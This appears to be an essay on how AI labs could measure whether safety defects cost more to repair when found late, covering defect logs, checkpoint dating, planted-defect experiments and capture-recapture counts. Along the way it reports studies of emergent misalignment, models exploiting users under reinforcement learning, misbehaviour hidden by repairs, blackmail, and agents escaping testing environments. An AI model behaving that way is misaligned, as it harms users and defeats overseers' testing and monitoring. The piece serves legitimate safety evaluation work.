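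The cost of a delay is harder to estimate because a lab can use its chips for something else. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so total use fell by only about 2%. The log should therefore list idle chips separately from chips moved to other work, and count the late release as its own item.

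The lab also has to decide what counts as a defect. Engineers adjust data and rewards constantly, and if they log only the changes that turn into big projects, early repairs will look rarer and more expensive than they are. A workable rule is to log every change engineers make because of unwanted behaviour, even if it takes five minutes.

### The safety debt register

A related proposal covers weaknesses that haven't yet caused a defect. In the position paper *We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, Wallich and Douglas (2026) define AI safety debt as the cost of closing the gaps between a system's actual safety approach and the approach it needs. They want developers to keep a register of these gaps, with a structured "debt card" for each.

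The register describes each gap in loan terms. Roughly, the principal is what closing the gap would cost today, the interest is how much waiting adds to that cost, and the exposure is the harm that could happen in the meantime. For example, a company might monitor its model by reading the model's written reasoning, which could work well now but fail if later models reason in ways that people can't follow. A register could list this gap years before anything went wrong, while a defect log would have no entry for it until then.

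The figures on a debt card are forecasts, and some will be very uncertain. Wallich and Douglas point out that closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem, in which case nobody can reliably estimate the principal. They also note that the harm largely falls on third parties and that attackers, or AI systems themselves, may exploit a gap.

Interest is another name for the delayed issue effect, so a company can't use its own estimate of interest as evidence for the effect, but it can check the estimate against the log. Suppose a card lists a principal of $1 million and interest of 5% a month. If the company waits a year, closing the gap should cost about $1.8 million. If the logged cost is only $1 million, waiting didn't make the repair more expensive. After a few dozen such comparisons, the company would know whether its forecasts of interest were accurate.

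### Dating a defect with old checkpoints

The stage of origin is the hardest field to fill in. Once staff know what a defect looks like, they can write a test for it and run it on checkpoints saved earlier in training. The defect became visible somewhere between the last checkpoint that passes and the first that fails. Defects can fade and return, so it is safer to start by testing every tenth checkpoint. If defects never disappeared, staff could instead halve the range with each test and find the first failing checkpoint among 100 in seven tests.

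*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used this method to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. The researchers saved checkpoints throughout 40 steps of fine-tuning on writing insecure code, then tested each one for the coding skill and the wider misbehaviour. In five of the seven runs that produced the misbehaviour, they found a checkpoint with at least 90% of the skill and no sign of the misbehaviour. A developer with such a checkpoint could repair the defect by going back to it.

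The date applies only to the run that staff tested. Two runs of the model Qwen3-235B differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training, but the last clean checkpoint was at step 24 in one and step 12 in the other.

The date when a problem seems to have begun also depends on the test. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) varied the share of incorrect code in a model's training data. As the share rose, a test for vulnerable code detected a problem slightly before tests of broader misbehaviour did. Two teams with different tests could therefore disagree about when the same problem began. Dating a problem is harder in base models, because they don't answer questions as an assistant would. Staff can rewrite the test as a passage for the model to continue, or give each checkpoint the same brief fine-tuning before testing it.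 The fine-tuning might create or hide the defect, though.

A flaw's origin is usually easier to find in ordinary software than in a language model. A software bug is often in particular lines of code, and the project's history shows who wrote them and when. In a language model, one stage of training can leave a weakness that becomes visible only in a later one. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) put models through reinforcement learning that gave them opportunities to exploit users harmfully. Three Qwen models of different sizes showed no tendency to do so at the start, but differed substantially by the end. The researchers concluded that susceptibility was a property of the starting model, and that they couldn't detect it by sampling the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning.

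A log that recorded only "reinforcement learning" as the origin would be misleading in this case, because earlier training may have determined which models were vulnerable. A better log would record both when the defect first became visible and the earliest change that would have prevented it. Staff can use old checkpoints to find when the defect appeared, but to find the earliest preventive change they have to alter the training and run it again.

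### Planting a defect and repairing it at different times

A lab can avoid the problem of tracing a defect's origin by planting a harmless defect in a model itself. It would save copies of the model at several points in training, repair each copy until all of them reached the same score on a held-out evaluation, and compare the costs. Sam and colleagues' experiment on when to add safety text is a partial template, but it varied the timing of prevention and didn't include repairs.

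The fictional port clerk in Baines and colleagues' experiments would make a suitable defect. The researchers invented the port, so models can't have learned about it from the web. They also trained a control model on the same number of tokens of unrelated text to separate the effect of the documents from the effect of extra training.

A full study might proceed as follows:

1. Plant the defect early in training.
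2. Save a copy of the model after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of training.
3. Repair each copy until the defect appears in, say, fewer than 1% of held-out tests.
4. Put each repaired copy through whatever training remains.
5. Test again, repair any copy in which the defect has returned, and add up the total cost.

The fourth and fifth steps matter because an early repair has to survive more training than a late one. If staff stopped counting costs after the first repair, early repairs would look cheaper than they are. The study also needs one model that never had the defect and one that has it but is never repaired.

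A large lab can afford the computing. Finishing the five repaired copies takes 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 0% of a full run, which adds up to two runs. The unrepaired model and the clean one take one run each, bringing the total to four. Doing everything three times takes 12 runs. At $35,000 each, the cost of a full run in *Alignment Pretraining*, they would cost $420,000, plus the cost of the repairs.

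Getting every copy to the same score is hard because a repair can hide a defect from the usual tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that learned to misbehave from training on insecure code. The researchers then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. On standard questions, it gave almost no misaligned answers. With a system prompt about coding, which resembled the insecure-code training, misaligned answers were ten times as common, but still only 0.41% of the total. At that rate, a tester would need about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

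The held-out evaluation should therefore include contexts similar to the one in which the model learned the defect, and it should vary the strength of the temptation. Baines and colleagues varied the price gap between the fair choice and the cheapest one. After training on a few examples that favoured profit, the model abandoned the fair choice more often as the gap grew. Two repairs could look equally good when the gap is small but differ when it is large.

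A model that scores well on such tests may still not be back to normal. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also looked at activity inside a misaligned model and found that further training on correct health information reduced the activity most closely linked to a "toxic persona", but not to its original level. Staff could measure this leftover activity in each copy to see whether late repairs leave more of it.

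This study would isolate the cost of repair, because staff know about the defect from the start. It couldn't show the cost of finding defects, or how many a lab could prevent for the same money.

### Assigning the budget at random

To test the budget question directly, a lab could start many small training runs and randomly assign each to one of three groups. One group would get extra money for safer training. Another would get the same amount for more evaluation and for fixing the defects it finds. The third would get nothing extra, as a baseline to show whether either kind of spending helps. A separate team would then count and rate the defects left in each model without knowing which group it came from.

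Random assignment matters because, in ordinary work, labs probably test a model hardest when they are already worried about it. Their records could therefore show more defects in heavily tested models even if the testing worked well.

Such a trial could detect only large differences. If the number of remaining defects varies by chance around an average of two, the lab would need about 24 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the average to one. In the earlier invented example, extra training left 2.1 defects and extra evaluation left 2.0. Telling those apart would take more than 3,000 runs per group. But a difference that small hardly affects harm, so the lab can choose whichever method costs less in total.

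The lab needs 72 runs, 24 in each of three groups. At $35,000 each, they would cost about $2.5 million, so the lab would probably use much smaller models.

### Estimating what everyone missed

The team that counts the remaining defects will miss some too. Capture-recapture, which biologists developed to estimate the size of animal populations, is one way to estimate how many. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers introduced it to software inspections in 1992.

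Suppose two teams test the same model separately. One finds 20 defects (a), the other finds 15 (b), and 10 of them are on both lists (m). The team with 15 found half of the other team's 20. If it also found half of all the defects in the model, the total (N) must be about 30:

N = a × b ÷ m = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The two lists contain 25 different defects, so both teams missed about 5.

The estimate of missed defects is very uncertain. It would be 10.5 if the teams had shared 8 defects instead of 10, and 2 if they had shared 12.

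The estimate is also usually too low, because the formula assumes that one team's chance of finding a defect doesn't depend on whether the other team found it. But some defects are easy for both teams to find, and others are hard for both. Suppose a model has 20 easy defects, each of which a team has an 80% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each team finds 18 defects, 13 of which both find. The formula gives a total of about 25, only 2 more than the 23 they found between them, but they missed 17. A defect that neither team could ever find, perhaps because the model always recognises a test, doesn't affect the estimate.

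Software researchers have found the same bias in practice. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the method underestimates the remaining faults because real inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. They improved the estimates with a correction based on past experience. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model* (2006) proposed another correction, based on how closely the inspectors' findings match.

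*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimate could be substantial. It recommends the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, the jackknife takes the number of different defects found and adds (k − 1) ÷ k times the number that only one team found, where k is the number of teams. In the example with easy and hard defects, it gives 23 + ½ × 10 = 28, which is better than 25 but still far below the true total of 40.

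An AI lab should therefore use at least four teams with different methods. One could attack the model with prompts, another could read transcripts of real use, a third could examine the model's internal activity, and a fourth could search the training data. Four copies of the same AI tester might all miss the same defects. The lab could also hide known defects in the model before the count. If the teams find only four of ten planted defects, they have probably also missed many natural ones.

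### Comparing model generations

Neither experiment shows what happens in a full-sized commercial model. A lab has to study its own releases to find that out. It could compare the defect logs of several models released before and after a change in its training recipe, run the same tests on all of them, and count incidents per million tasks in real use.

The claim is hard to test mainly because labs rarely change only one thing at a time. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also strengthened its training environments, expanded its monitoring, and began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. If its next models cause fewer incidents, outsiders won't be able to tell which of these changes was responsible. Anthropic's broad repair for blackmail presents the same problem.

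A lab with several lines of models could change the training recipe in one line before the others. Suppose incidents fall from 8 to 4 per million tasks in the line with the new recipe, and from 8 to 6 in a line without it. Something else probably reduced incidents by about 2 in both lines, so the recipe accounts for a reduction of 2 rather than 4. A lab with only one line could compare the old and new recipes on a smaller version of the new model.

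### Other explanations for the results

As with long-hidden software bugs, defects that staff find late may take longer to repair because they are subtler, not because of the delay. The planted-defect study avoids this problem by using the same defect every time. For natural defects, a lab could decide at random whether to run each routine test halfway through training or at the end, so that late discovery would depend on chance rather than on how subtle the defect was. The lab shouldn't delay tests for the most dangerous capabilities, so this method wouldn't cover the defects that matter most.

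Severity ratings can also distort the comparison, especially if whoever finds a defect also rates it. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) tested how 24 combinations of AI models and settings searched software for vulnerabilities. The models rated 91 of the 265 underlying flaws as high or critical. Feedback from the software's maintainers suggested that such ratings were typically too high, partly because the models couldn't see every other safeguard. In a lab's log, severity ratings should come from people who don't know who found a defect or when.

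Growing capability can work in the opposite direction. EconoTimes reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed the kinds of task they assigned. But if agents are improving this quickly, a defect found in October may take less human work to repair than the same defect would have in March, which could hide a real delayed issue effect. More capable models can also do more harm and may be harder to test, so comparisons between model generations need to account for all these changes.

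Training on the tests would make the final scores unreliable, as Anthropic found with its tests for blackmail. The people making repairs therefore shouldn't see the final evaluation, and the lab should replace that evaluation once it has influenced several rounds of repairs.

Small models may not behave like large ones. When Baines and colleagues midtrained Gemma-3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, its behaviour didn't change at any dose they tried, though midtraining did affect their larger models. A lab that tested only the small model would have concluded that midtraining was worthless for prevention. Labs should test at least three sizes and check whether the result grows, shrinks or reverses as models get larger.

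### Results that would support or refute the claim

Before running any of these studies, the lab should write down which results would change its budget. Otherwise, it will be tempted to interpret an unclear result as support for what it already does.

| Study | Supports moving money into training | Counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted defect | Even the cheapest lasting repair costs several times as much at later checkpoints | Repairs cost about the same at every checkpoint, or less at later ones |
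| Random budgets | Safer training leaves less harm and repair work for the same money | More evaluation does better, or safer training does no better than no extra spending |
| Model generations | New tests and real use both improve, mainly in the line with the new recipe | Only familiar tests improve, or every line improves equally |

The studies could disagree. If repair costs rise steeply but extra evaluation does better than safer training, the lab should test earlier. Prevention is worth the money even without a delayed issue effect if safer training does better while repair costs stay flat.

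### What labs already publish

Some published accounts already resemble entries in a defect log. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed and that staff saw when they began using a model designed for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It then improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole tasks and restored limited access. The account says how the failures were found and lists the repairs in order. If it also gave the hours, GPU-hours and dates for each step, it would be a usable record of the cost of finding the failures late.

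OpenAI's November data on research tasks are closer to what a log should record. The company groups tasks by type and by how long they would take a person, then estimates how often agents complete them without help. From August to mid-October, the estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that runs finished models. A lab that can classify its work this finely could probably also label the tasks that involve finding or fixing safety defects.

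The method would need some changes. OpenAI's September report left out tasks whose outcome its AI classifier couldn't determine. Applying that rule to a defect log would remove cases where nobody knows whether a repair worked, which probably include some of the most expensive ones.

OpenAI also reported that contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026. It attributed the increase to new staff, people moving from other work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. This is the closest thing to a public figure for the growth of a lab's safety effort, although OpenAI calls it a proxy, not a full count of time worked. It would help answer the budget question if OpenAI separated work on training from work on evaluation and showed what each achieved.

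Companies sometimes publish the compute overhead of a single safeguard. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate for the monitoring it introduced that summer. A lab could compare that overhead with the number and severity of the defects the monitoring catches, and with what it could achieve by using the same computing power in training.

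Outsiders can test the claim only to a limited extent because labs rarely disclose their training data or rewards in detail. Without those details, outsiders can't tell when a defect arose or identify a change in the training method. Some details have to stay private because describing an unrepaired defect could help people exploit it.

Legal risk gives companies another reason to keep quiet. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. A careful record of defects and the harm they caused could help the plaintiff in such a case, so a company that expects lawsuits may prefer not to write such a record.

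Labs can test the claim without publishing everything, though. The delayed issue effect is a ratio, so a lab could report that late repairs cost three times as much as early repairs of similarly severe problems without revealing either amount. Outsiders would still need a reason to trust the figure. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The pilot's rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors with similar access could check a sample of log entries against the original records, or act as the separate team that counts remaining defects.

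The log could also go into paperwork that labs already expect to produce. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines include investigations of misalignment incidents. If several labs recorded those investigations in the same format, an independent body could pool them, as the Software Engineering Institute did for the 171-project study.
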